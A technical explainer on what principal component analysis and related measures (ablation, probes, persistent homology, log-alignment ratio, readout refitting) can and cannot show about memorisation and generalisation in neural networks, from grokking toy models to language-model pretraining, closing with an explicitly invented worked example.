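Suppose a researcher finds 15 embeddings on a perfect circle in counting order. The network may have learned addition modulo 15 from part of the table and be able to answer the missing sums. Or it may have memorised all the links of a 15-node ring, leaving none to predict. The explained variance, the plot and the result of a shuffled-label test would be the same in both cases. They show that the embeddings encode how the inputs relate, but not whether the network memorised its training data.

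A network that has memorised its data can still answer new questions correctly. The path-star networks had memorised every link, and the resulting geometry helped them find paths that were not in their training data. Memorisation can therefore take forms other than a lookup table of unrelated vectors.

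## Image classifiers and language models

Most of the networks discussed so far were small, and researchers mostly analysed their embedding tables. In image classifiers and large language models, researchers usually apply PCA instead to *activations*, the vectors that a network's layers compute for a particular input. Baek and colleagues' plots of GPT-2's word embeddings are an exception.

An embedding table has a fixed set of rows, but an activation matrix has one row for each input the researcher feeds in, recorded at a chosen layer and, in a language model, at a chosen position in the text. The same network can therefore give very different values of explained variance depending on these choices.

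The random baseline also becomes less useful. The rows of an embedding table start out unrelated, so any clear excess over the baseline must come from training. But two photographs of shirts have similar pixels, so they produce similar activations even in an untrained network. For 15,000 unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions, two components would explain 0.2% of the variance, and the effective dimension would be about 1,900. Almost any real activations are far more concentrated than that, whatever the network has learned. Activations for the same inputs in an untrained network, or in the same network at another stage of training, are a more informative baseline.

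### Classifiers trained on wrong labels

A researcher can force a classifier to memorise by giving random labels to some of its training images. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, did this with several networks and image datasets. At a corruption level of 80%, each image had an 80% chance of getting a random label. With ten classes, this changes 72% of the labels, because one random label in ten is correct. Most of the networks still fitted nearly all their training labels, including the wrong ones, but they did much worse on correctly labelled test images.

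At each layer, Ketha and Ramaswamy collected the activations of all training images with the same label and counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of their variance. If memorisation makes activations more diffuse, this count should rise with corruption. The count rose in MLPs trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and in a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). But it fell in AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories.

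Part of the rise could come from how the images are grouped. With random labels, the images labelled "shirt" include shoes and coats. Suppose each of ten kinds of clothing varies along five directions of its own, all equally strong. A correctly labelled class then needs five components, while a randomly labelled class needs fifty because it contains all ten kinds, even if no image's activations change. But grouping cannot fully explain the rise, because Ketha and Ramaswamy also report an increase when they group the images by their true labels.

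They do not explain the fall in AlexNet. One possible cause is that their PCA centres each class on zero by adding the negative of every activation vector to the data, instead of subtracting the class mean, so the average activation counts as variance. If the average has a squared length of 99 and the activations vary around it with a total variance of 1, one component accounts for at least 99% of the total, however many directions the activations vary in. Corruption could therefore lower the count by making the average longer relative to the variation around it.

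The AlexNet comparison also starts from networks that generalise poorly. With correct labels, AlexNet fitted over 99% of the training images in both collections but classified only 37% of the test images correctly on CIFAR-100 and 16% on Tiny ImageNet. The fall in the count therefore does not reflect a clean comparison between generalisation and memorisation.

Ketha and Ramaswamy were mainly interested in whether networks that memorise wrong labels still hold information about the right ones. To find out, they built a simple classifier, or *probe*, from the principal components of each class. For a new image, it measures the angle between the activation vector and each class's subspace, and chooses the class with the smallest angle. They built one version with the corrupted labels and another with the true ones. The table shows accuracy on test images, using the best layer for each probe:

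| Network and data | Network, correct labels | Network, 80% corruption | Probe, corrupted labels | Probe, true labels | Component count with corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 98% | 32% | 83% | 96% | Rises |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 91% | 26% | 74% | 80% | Rises |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 56% | 20% | 32% | 48% | Rises |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 37% | 3% | 5% | 15% | Falls |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 16% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 2% | Falls |

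The last three columns describe networks trained with corrupted labels. The MNIST network misclassified two thirds of the test images, yet its activations separated the ten digits almost perfectly. Even when every training label was random and the network performed at chance, a probe trained on the true labels reached 95% accuracy.

Some of this information comes from the images themselves. At 80% corruption on MNIST, the probe with corrupted labels did no better on the trained network than on an untrained one. With true labels, at least one layer of every trained network beat its untrained counterpart. Training on wrong labels had therefore made the true classes easier for a probe to identify in some layers, although the networks' own predictions were poor. The component count does not show this improvement, and it does not reliably rise or fall as memorisation increases.

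### Three phases of pretraining

The best evidence for a link between concentration and generalisation in language models comes from Li, Agrawal and colleagues' *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025). They studied models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters from two families, Pythia and OLMo-2. The developers of both families have published checkpoints from *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text.

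For each checkpoint, Li and colleagues fed in 15,000 passages of web text and recorded the final layer's activation at the last token of each passage. They calculated RankMe, which has the same formula as effective dimension. They also fitted a curve in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), so a larger α means more concentrated variance. In 2,048 dimensions, α = 1 gives an effective dimension of about 280, and α = 2 gives about 5.

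Training loss fell almost steadily, but effective dimension went down, up and down again:

| Phase | Effective dimension | Behaviour of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Collapses | Early text is highly repetitive |
| Expansion | Grows two- to threefold | Agreement with short word sequences in the training data reaches its peak |
| Contraction | Falls | This agreement levels off or declines slightly, while accuracy on trivia questions rises sharply |

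The pattern appeared in both families and at other layers, although the largest OLMo-2 model in the study showed signs of further expansion and contraction later. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, a 2026 paper, uses a different measure of dimension and finds the same drop, recovery and late fall in Pythia-1.4B.

To measure memorisation, Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models with an *n-gram model*, which predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed the preceding n − 1 tokens in the training data. Their version uses the longest preceding sequence that occurs in that data. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that a Pythia model and the n-gram model assign to the correct answers to trivia questions in the TriviaQA dataset. In 89% of cases, the longest matching sequence had at most five tokens, so the score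 mainly reflects short, local patterns.

The activations are diffuse while the model memorises and become compact as it improves, as expected under the PCA test. However, the model memorises short word patterns, which also help it predict text that it has never seen, rather than a lookup table of unrelated items. To answer most trivia questions, a model must also have stored facts from its training data, because no rule gives the answers. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement in trivia to the use of longer contexts, but the contraction of the activations also coincided with better recall of stored facts, so it cannot serve as a sign that the model had stopped memorising.

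### What the correlation establishes

Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational". Across the checkpoints of each model, the correlation between effective dimension and accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was between −0.62 and −0.89. However, accuracy also improved during the expansion, when effective dimension was rising. Two quantities that both drift during training will correlate even if neither affects the other, and successive checkpoints are not independent observations. The Pythia models are not fully independent either, because they all trained on the same data in the same order.

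The correlation establishes a repeatable order of events within these model families, but it does not show that contraction caused the improvement, or that one checkpoint's effective dimension is enough to tell how well the model generalises.

A toy model in the same paper suggests a cause for the contraction that does not involve generalisation. The model has a linear layer that computes features and another that classifies them. Its effective dimension expands and then contracts if some classes are more common than others and there are fewer feature dimensions than classes. When Li and colleagues removed either condition, they saw only a steady expansion that levelled off. With both conditions, common classes separate first, and rare classes then reuse the directions that are already strongest. The theory behind the toy model assumes that learning one example leaves the outputs for all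 others unchanged, so contraction can occur where there is no shared rule to discover.

Contraction can also accompany a loss of ability. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a language model retrained on numerical time series became worse at predicting text, and the effective rank of its activations on text fell from about 165 to 25. Li and colleagues saw a milder trade-off in a model during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. As effective dimension fell, the model solved more competition mathematics problems within 16 attempts but fewer within 256, which suggests that its solutions became less varied.

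A similar measure on the weights also fails to predict performance reliably. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examines the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final activations into scores for each token. The matrix's effective rank did not reliably predict how well OLMo models learned from Python code in later training, and it was largely independent of how much they forgot.

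One intervention by Li and colleagues has a direct bearing on plots of the first two components. They removed the leading principal components from the models' activations, or kept only those components, and measured accuracy on SciQ, where guessing among the four options would score 0.25:

| Model | Unchanged | First 10 removed | Only first 10 kept | Only first 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
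| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

The ten highest-variance components were neither necessary nor sufficient for answering the questions. A plot of the first two would have left out nearly everything the models needed for this task.

### A few extreme vectors can create a high score

Language models often produce *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few positions in the text, most often the first. The affected tokens attract a large share of the model's attention, mostly regardless of what the text is about. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how strongly these values affect PCA. The percentages are the variance explained by the first component alone, in a middle layer of each model:

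| Model | All positions | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.59% | 2.85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.52% | 66.73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.65% | 91.60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87% | 99.68% |

Very few vectors can produce such values. Suppose 99 vectors out of 100 have a total variance of 1 and the remaining one lies 50 units away from their mean. The distant vector adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 50² = 24.75 to the variance, all in one direction, so the first component explains at least 96%. As in Zhong and Andreas's frozen transformers, the high concentration of variance does not come from a learned rule.

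Effective dimension is no more reliable, because a single component can dominate it. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, but if one component holds 96.66% of the variance, the effective dimension cannot exceed 1.4, even if the remaining variance is spread evenly over the other dimensions.

The same distortion can hide errors in other methods that use explained variance. Delisle and Tan trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rebuild each activation vector from a small number of learned features. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

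Excluding the first position solves the problem in GPT-2 but not in every model. In Gemma-2-2B, the first component's share of the variance fell to 14.87% only when Delisle and Tan also excluded special tokens. The input format also matters. Llama-3.1-8B normally receives a start-of-text token, and without it the first component still explained 91.25% of the variance after they excluded the first position. In Qwen3-8B, they removed activations more than five times as long as the median. In an early layer, this removed only 0.8% of the activations but reduced the first component's share from 99.71% to 2.91%.

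The effect also varies between layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations appear abruptly within one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that these activations compress a model's representations, and confirms this in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. Explained variance can therefore jump from one layer to the next without any change in how the model represents the relations between words.

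This is a reason for caution about the three phases of pretraining, but it probably does not explain them away. Li and colleagues took their main measurements from the last token and the final layer, where massive activations have less influence. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that the first component explained about 93–94% of the variance in an early and a middle layer but 11% in the final one. Li and colleagues' measurements at intermediate layers are more likely to be affected.

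Vision models can have the same distortion. In DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, the first component explained 96% of the variance in the activations for small image patches, compared with 4% in a version with extra tokens for storing intermediate results.

### A readable signal outside the leading components

The opposite error occurs when a relation is easy to read from the activations but takes up little of their variance. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found an example in Llama-3.2-1B, which they fine-tuned on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set at a time in a known order. They replaced the real names with made-up ones so that the model could not use what it already knew about these people.

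They then asked the model new questions about these people and recorded its activations. A linear probe trained on some people from the first and last sets could tell which of the two sets other people came from with about 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues shuffled the probe's labels, used a model without the extra training, or mixed all six sets together from the start. The activations therefore contained information about when the model had learned about each person.

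PCA did not reveal that the activations distinguished earlier from later training. In a version of the experiment with two training stages, the first component explained less than 7% of the variance, the second less than 6%, and the first ten together less than 30%. The groups from the two stages overlapped completely on a plot of the first two components.

A probe can classify accurately using a direction that holds very little of the variance. For example, suppose two equally large groups are each normally distributed along one direction, with different means. A probe classifies 90% of cases correctly if the means are 2.56 within-group standard deviations apart. If the variation within the groups along this direction is 0.1% of the total variance, the difference between the means adds about 0.16%. The direction then holds only about 0.26% of the total variance, and PCA could rank hundreds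 of other directions above it.

Averaging the activations first makes the signal much more prominent. Krasheninnikov and colleagues applied PCA to the mean activations from each of six training stages. The first two components explained 82% of the variance between the means, and the means lay along a slight curve in training order. The same two components explained only 1.13% of the variance of the individual activations.

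## Tests that settle what the projection leaves open

A researcher can test whether a network generalises by running it on cases left out of training, and whether its later layers use the arrangement seen in a PCA plot by altering the embeddings and running the network again. Other measures describe the embeddings without reducing them to two axes, or assess the quality of a network's internal vectors separately from that of its answers.

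### Accuracy on held-out cases

For addition modulo 59, guessing is right 1.7% of the time, so held-out accuracy well above that shows that the network has learned more than its training answers. Held-out accuracy measures generalisation directly, provided the held-out cases are really new. Suppose the training set is a random 60% of all 3,481 ordered pairs, and the network adds the two embeddings before processing them further. It then cannot distinguish 3 + 7 from 7 + 3. For about 59% of the held-out pairs, the same sum in the other order is in the training set, so a pure lookup table would score about 60%. Treating both orders as one case when splitting the data prevents this.

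A model's accuracy on new cases also depends on how they differ from the training cases. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models were perfect when the pattern of opening and closing was familiar but the bracket types were different, and nearly perfect when the pattern was new. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

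Held-out accuracy does not identify the rule a network uses. Zhong and colleagues described two ways of adding on a circle, the clock and the pizza, and both can answer every sum. The embeddings show which frequencies a network uses, but telling the two rules apart requires the output scores. As Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the pizza multiplies the clock's score by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, so the correct answer's score depends on the distance between a and b. Waves of the clock's form still explain 81% of the variance in a pizza's scores, so explained variance is also a poor guide. *Distance irrelevance* is a better one. It is near 1 when the correct answer's score does not depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues reported 0.85 for a clock and 0.17 for a pizza, and the networks of Sager and colleagues scored above 0.97.

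Researchers cannot always test a network on held-out cases. A network that memorises a ring of nodes must be trained on every link, and the training data of a published language model may be unknown. Researchers can still test the network with questions that combine the memorised facts, such as the path questions of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, or examine its internal vectors.

### Keeping or deleting components

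In *component ablation*, the researcher replaces every embedding with its projection onto the first k principal components, adds back the mean, and runs the network without retraining it. In the reverse test, the researcher deletes those components and keeps the rest. Measuring training and held-out accuracy separately shows whether the solution that depends on those components is memorised or general.

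For 59 unrelated vectors in 128 dimensions, the first two components hold about 9% of the variance. Deleting them shortens the distances between embeddings by only about 5%, so a lookup table should still work. Keeping only these two puts all 59 inputs so close together in a plane that the lookup table should fail. A rule that uses a single circle should fail when the two components are deleted and still work when only they are kept. Testing a rule that uses five circles requires keeping or deleting ten components, because two components contain at most one circle.

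| Solution | Leading components kept | Leading components deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Training accuracy collapses | Training accuracy barely changes |
| Rule, with k large enough to include every circle | Both accuracies unchanged | Both fall to about chance |
| Rule plus memorised answers | Held-out accuracy stays the same or rises | Training accuracy stays high, held-out accuracy falls to chance |

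Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, made a similar prediction for frequencies and tested it on a transformer that added numbers modulo 113. The transformer's output scores depended on ten directions in the last hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Keeping only these directions halved the already tiny loss. Deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. The embedding table had six strong frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five, so a circle can be prominent in the embeddings even when the network hardly uses it.

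Ablation can also reveal a rule before held-out accuracy does. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, this transformer's held-out loss stayed flat, but its performance on the training data depended increasingly on the five frequencies. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) reports that restricting transformers' output scores to the eight strongest frequencies produced correct held-out answers earlier in training than the full scores did, because the restriction removed memorised terms.

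The number of components to keep is not obvious in advance. Sager and colleagues kept or removed the strongest of the 15 frequencies in networks that add modulo 31, then did the same with randomly chosen frequencies. The strongest frequencies mattered more than the random ones at every number from 2 to 14, but the networks needed roughly seven to nine frequencies to retain 95% of their held-out accuracy. The random comparison is important because deleting anything gives the later layers inputs unlike those in training, which can itself lower accuracy.

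*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an image classifier lost 0.05 percentage points of accuracy with only 9 of the 512 components before the output, and 3 points with only 8. The 9 components held 90% of the variance. The experiment shows only that the other 503 components were unnecessary for the images tested, although the paper presents it as evidence that geometry affects generalisation. The result also does not carry over to Li and colleagues' language models, which could not answer science questions from their ten leading components.

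Small components can also be necessary. In transformers trained on modular subtraction, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) finds several frequencies that look minor but increase the loss when deleted. Keeping only the strong frequencies makes the loss significantly worse, unlike in modular addition.

Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, reports a more extreme case for weight matrices. Xu trained transformers on three modular tasks at once, then truncated the changes in their weights since initialisation, keeping only the largest components. Even when these retained about 88% of the changes' total squared size, accuracy stayed near chance. This may overstate how many components the solution needs. Part of each change cancels the random initial weights, and this part is spread across many small components. Dropping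 them puts random values back into the network. Xu's results fit this explanation, because truncation did the most damage in networks with strong weight decay, which removes more of the initial weights.

### Variance and importance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested directly whether the features that matter to a network also have high variance. They trained an MLP on lists of 32 binary digits to give two separate answers. The easy one was the value of a particular digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned both perfectly, including on held-out lists, and produced each answer with the same kind of final step.

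In the layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the first two components showed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its output for the hard feature was at chance until they kept at least four components. Deleting the leading components instead harmed the easy output more than the hard one.

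They then took the average difference between the vectors for the two values of a feature and added or subtracted multiples of it. A large enough change reversed the network's answer for that feature on every list without changing its answer for the other. A smaller change was enough for the hard feature because its two values were closer together. The network therefore used both features, although only one was visible in the plot.

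The imbalance came partly from the order of learning. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Nonlinear features can also take several forms inside a network, which spreads their variance over more directions. Rare features accounted for less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. But the bias does not always favour the easy feature. In some image classifiers, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although the classifiers learned colour faster.

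A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme theoretical example. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the computation can be exact while the stored values look like noise. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such an encoding, but the example shows that a shapeless plot is not enough to conclude that a model has learned no rule.

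### Simplifications that work only on familiar data

The experiments of Friedman and colleagues show why an ablation needs held-out cases of more than one kind. Their bracket models had 32-dimensional vectors in the attention head that matches closing brackets to opening ones. The team computed the main directions of these vectors from 1,000 training strings and projected them onto the first few. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made almost identical predictions to the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, where the original was nearly perfect, the simplified model often disagreed with it.

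The leading directions showed whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. This helps because a closing bracket can match only an opening bracket at the same depth, but it does not distinguish depth 5 from depth 3 or 7. The simplified model therefore tended to attend to a position an even number of places away from the correct bracket. Familiar strings seldom required telling apart depths that were both odd or both even, so testing on those strings alone would have suggested that four dimensions contained the whole solution.

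The problem also appeared in four-layer transformers trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions of these models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gap came from an attention head that copies words from earlier in the text. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and 61% for the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, possibly because context usually reveals which bracket comes next.

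A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the bracket models to attend only to the highest-scoring position, the simplified models did slightly better than the originals on deeply nested strings. All these networks were small, and the team simplified one part at a time, so the size of the effect in large language models is unknown.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that PCA can find only directions that vary in the data supplied, and the training strings contain no very deeply nested brackets. The second is that the necessary directions are present but have little variance, as in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues. Including the new cases in the PCA would help with the first problem but not the second.

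### Loops and local dimension

Persistent homology looks for loops without choosing any axes. The calculation uses the distances between all the embeddings:

1. Start with a threshold of zero and raise it gradually.
2. Connect two points once their distance is below the threshold, and fill in a triangle once all three of its sides are connected.
3. Record the threshold at which each loop appears and the threshold at which triangles fill it in.
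4. Take the difference, which is the loop's *persistence*.

For 59 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at 0.11, the distance between neighbours, and disappears at about 1.75, so its persistence is 1.64. Perpendicular vectors of equal length are all the same distance apart, so every connection forms at once and no loop appears.

Tang and colleagues applied this to embeddings for addition modulo 197. During memorisation, the strongest loop had a persistence of about 0.08. As the networks generalised, it rose to 0.29–0.35 in MLPs and 0.20–0.25 in transformers. These values are well below that of a clean circle. This is unsurprising if the networks used several frequencies, but the scale also depends on how Tang and colleagues normalised the embeddings.

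They also shuffled some of the training labels so that some sums had wrong answers. With up to 10% of the labels shuffled, the transformers still generalised and the loop still appeared. With 20% or more, they memorised the training data without generalising, and the association between loop strength and accuracy mostly disappeared. In the MLPs, this association was less reliable in the embedding tables, where it varied widely between runs, than in the deeper layers.

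Accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the loop did in the transformers, and at about the same time as the loop in the MLPs. Truong found that compression lagged most in MLPs, so a loop can apparently become prominent well before the embeddings finish compressing.

Persistence depends only on distances, so shuffling the labels leaves it unchanged, and a memorised ring produces a loop just as a learned rule does. Overlap between immediate neighbours is also enough to produce a loop. In the earlier construction where each embedding shares one term with each neighbour, neighbours are √2 apart and all other pairs are 2 apart, which gives a loop with a persistence of 0.59, or 0.42 relative to the points' distance from their centre. The method also detects little when the structure is a line, a lattice or a set of attributes. On handwritten digits, Tang and colleagues saw no dominant loop even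 as accuracy improved.

*Local intrinsic dimension* is the number of directions in which the data spread out near a given point. The usual estimator, TwoNN, compares the distances r₁ and r₂ from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/d, so the second neighbour is typically about 22% further away than the first in 5 dimensions and 5% further in 20. A curved line has a local dimension of 1 even if PCA needs many components to contain it.

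Tang and colleagues estimated the dimension from 2,000 activation vectors in their transformers. It rose to 20–25 during memorisation and fell to about 5 at generalisation. Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues, in *Less is More*, also found a drop at the onset of grokking. In a language model learning to classify emotions in dialogue, the dimension fell at first and then rose as the model overfitted. The measure needs no labels, but it does need many points, so it suits activations better than small embedding tables. Both teams used neighbourhoods of 64 points in their grokking experiments, while an embedding table for addition modulo 59 has only 59 rows.

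### Alignment in the unembedding matrix

The *log-alignment ratio* (LAR) uses a network's weights and its activations together. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, compute it for the unembedding matrix, the network's last layer. If pᵢ is the share of the matrix's squared singular values in direction i, and qᵢ is the share of the activations' squared length in that direction, then

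LAR = 1 + ½ logₙ Σ pᵢqᵢ,

where n is the number of dimensions. Suppose the weights and the activations are both spread evenly over the same k directions. The sum is then k × 1/k² = 1/k, which gives

k = n^(2(1 − LAR)).

With n = 128, an LAR of 0.5 corresponds to 128 directions, 0.65 to 30 and 0.72 to 15.

Shehper and Vaswani trained transformers on the tasks introduced by Power and colleagues. Networks that generalised ended above 0.65, and those that did not ended at or below it. Shehper and Vaswani also compared k with the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the final activations. At the end of training, the two numbers typically differed by about 3 in networks that had generalised. When the networks had only memorised, the difference was about 25, because the activations were more diffuse than LAR implied. The formula is therefore least accurate when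 researchers would most want to diagnose memorisation.

LAR can also be used on larger models. Shehper and Vaswani trained ten language models with 3 billion parameters, using two optimisers and datasets of 200 million to 100 billion tokens. Each model trained on 2 billion tokens in total, so the smallest dataset was repeated about ten times. Five of the models overfitted. With the largest dataset, LAR fell slowly and then levelled off, but it fell much faster in models approaching overfitting. With the Adam optimiser, it fell by up to 0.0116 per 1,000 steps on the smallest dataset and by up to 0.0022 on the largest.

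Measuring LAR needs almost no extra computation and no held-out text. However, the largest singular value in these models was about three times the next, so LAR mostly tracked one direction and the formula for k did not apply. The closest match with overfitting came from subtracting the LAR of the model trained on the largest dataset, which a researcher with limited data could not do. Shehper and Vaswani describe the evidence as correlational because they did not test whether changing the alignment would prevent overfitting.

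### Good representations with poor answers

A network can arrange its inputs well and still answer new cases badly. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) examine this in *Two Speeds of Learning* by splitting a network into an encoder, which produces the last hidden vector, and a *readout*, the final matrix that turns this vector into scores. They keep the encoder fixed, fit a new linear readout on the same training cases, and compare its held-out accuracy with the network's own. If the new readout does much better, the encoder's vectors contain useful information that the original readout does not use.

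Another test measures the *critical dimension*, which is the smallest number of dimensions to which the vectors can be randomly projected with those for different answers still linearly separable at least half the time. A lower value means that the answers are easier to separate. Across modular addition, permutations and a parity task, 20–80% of the total fall in critical dimension on training cases came before grokking began, as did 5–50% of the fall on held-out cases. The encoder was therefore already improving while held-out accuracy stayed low.

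Over the same period, updates to the readout fitted the training cases better than the held-out ones. This bias was usually strongest after training accuracy reached 100% and before grokking began, and was much smaller in comparison networks that generalised without a delay. It could be one reason why, in some networks, Swaroop found most of the rule before it affected their answers.

Delayed improvement can occur without a rule forming. Chou and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment in which a network seemed to grok handwritten digits after training on only 1,000 images, with initial weights more than four times their usual size. The network ended at about 80% accuracy, whereas a standard classifier reaches nearly 98%. Before the apparent grokking, the refitted readout became less accurate and the critical dimension rose, so the encoder was getting worse. With ordinary initial weights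 and more data, the deterioration and the delay disappeared.

The split is at the last layer, so it gives only limited evidence about an embedding table. If the embeddings form a perfect circle but the middle layers fail to add the angles, a new linear readout will also do badly. Such a result means the fault is somewhere before the readout, and the researcher has to test the earlier layers separately to find it.

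### A procedure for one network

Suppose an MLP with 128-dimensional embeddings has learned addition modulo 59. Counting a + b and b + a as one sum, there are 1,770 sums, and the researcher trains on 1,062 of them and holds out 708. The results below are invented to show how each affects the next decision.

1. **Measure both accuracies.** The network gets 100% of the training sums and 98% of the held-out ones right, so it has learned more than a lookup table. If held-out accuracy had been 5%, the researcher would refit the readout before concluding that the network had only memorised. A new readout that scored 70% would show that the last hidden layer already contained much of the solution.

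2. **Check that the embeddings have settled, and compare them with a baseline.** Over the last several checkpoints, the components no longer change. The first two explain 24% of the variance, compared with 9% for random vectors, but their plot is shapeless. Eight components stand out and together explain 81%.

3. **Identify the components.** Fourier transforms sort the eight into four pairs, each with its own frequency, and every component has a circularity above 0.9. In 1,000 label shuffles, each with the same search over components and frequencies, none exceeds 0.5. The plot was shapeless because its two axes belong to different circles.

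4. **Keep and delete the components.** With only these eight, accuracy stays at 100% and 98%. Without them, it falls to 3% and 2%. Deleting eight of the remaining components changes neither figure. The network therefore needs the circles and nothing else in the embedding table. If training accuracy had stayed at 90% without them, the network would also have stored many individual answers.

5. **Test the proposed rule on the outputs.** The score of the correct answer hardly depends on the difference between the two inputs, and distance irrelevance is 0.96. This favours the clock over the pizza.

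6. **Repeat the analysis on new training runs.** The researcher trains five more networks from different random seeds, applies the same choices and reports all five. The frequencies may differ between runs. If one network generalises but keeps its accuracy when its circles are deleted, the explanation does not hold for that network, and the search moves to its later layers.
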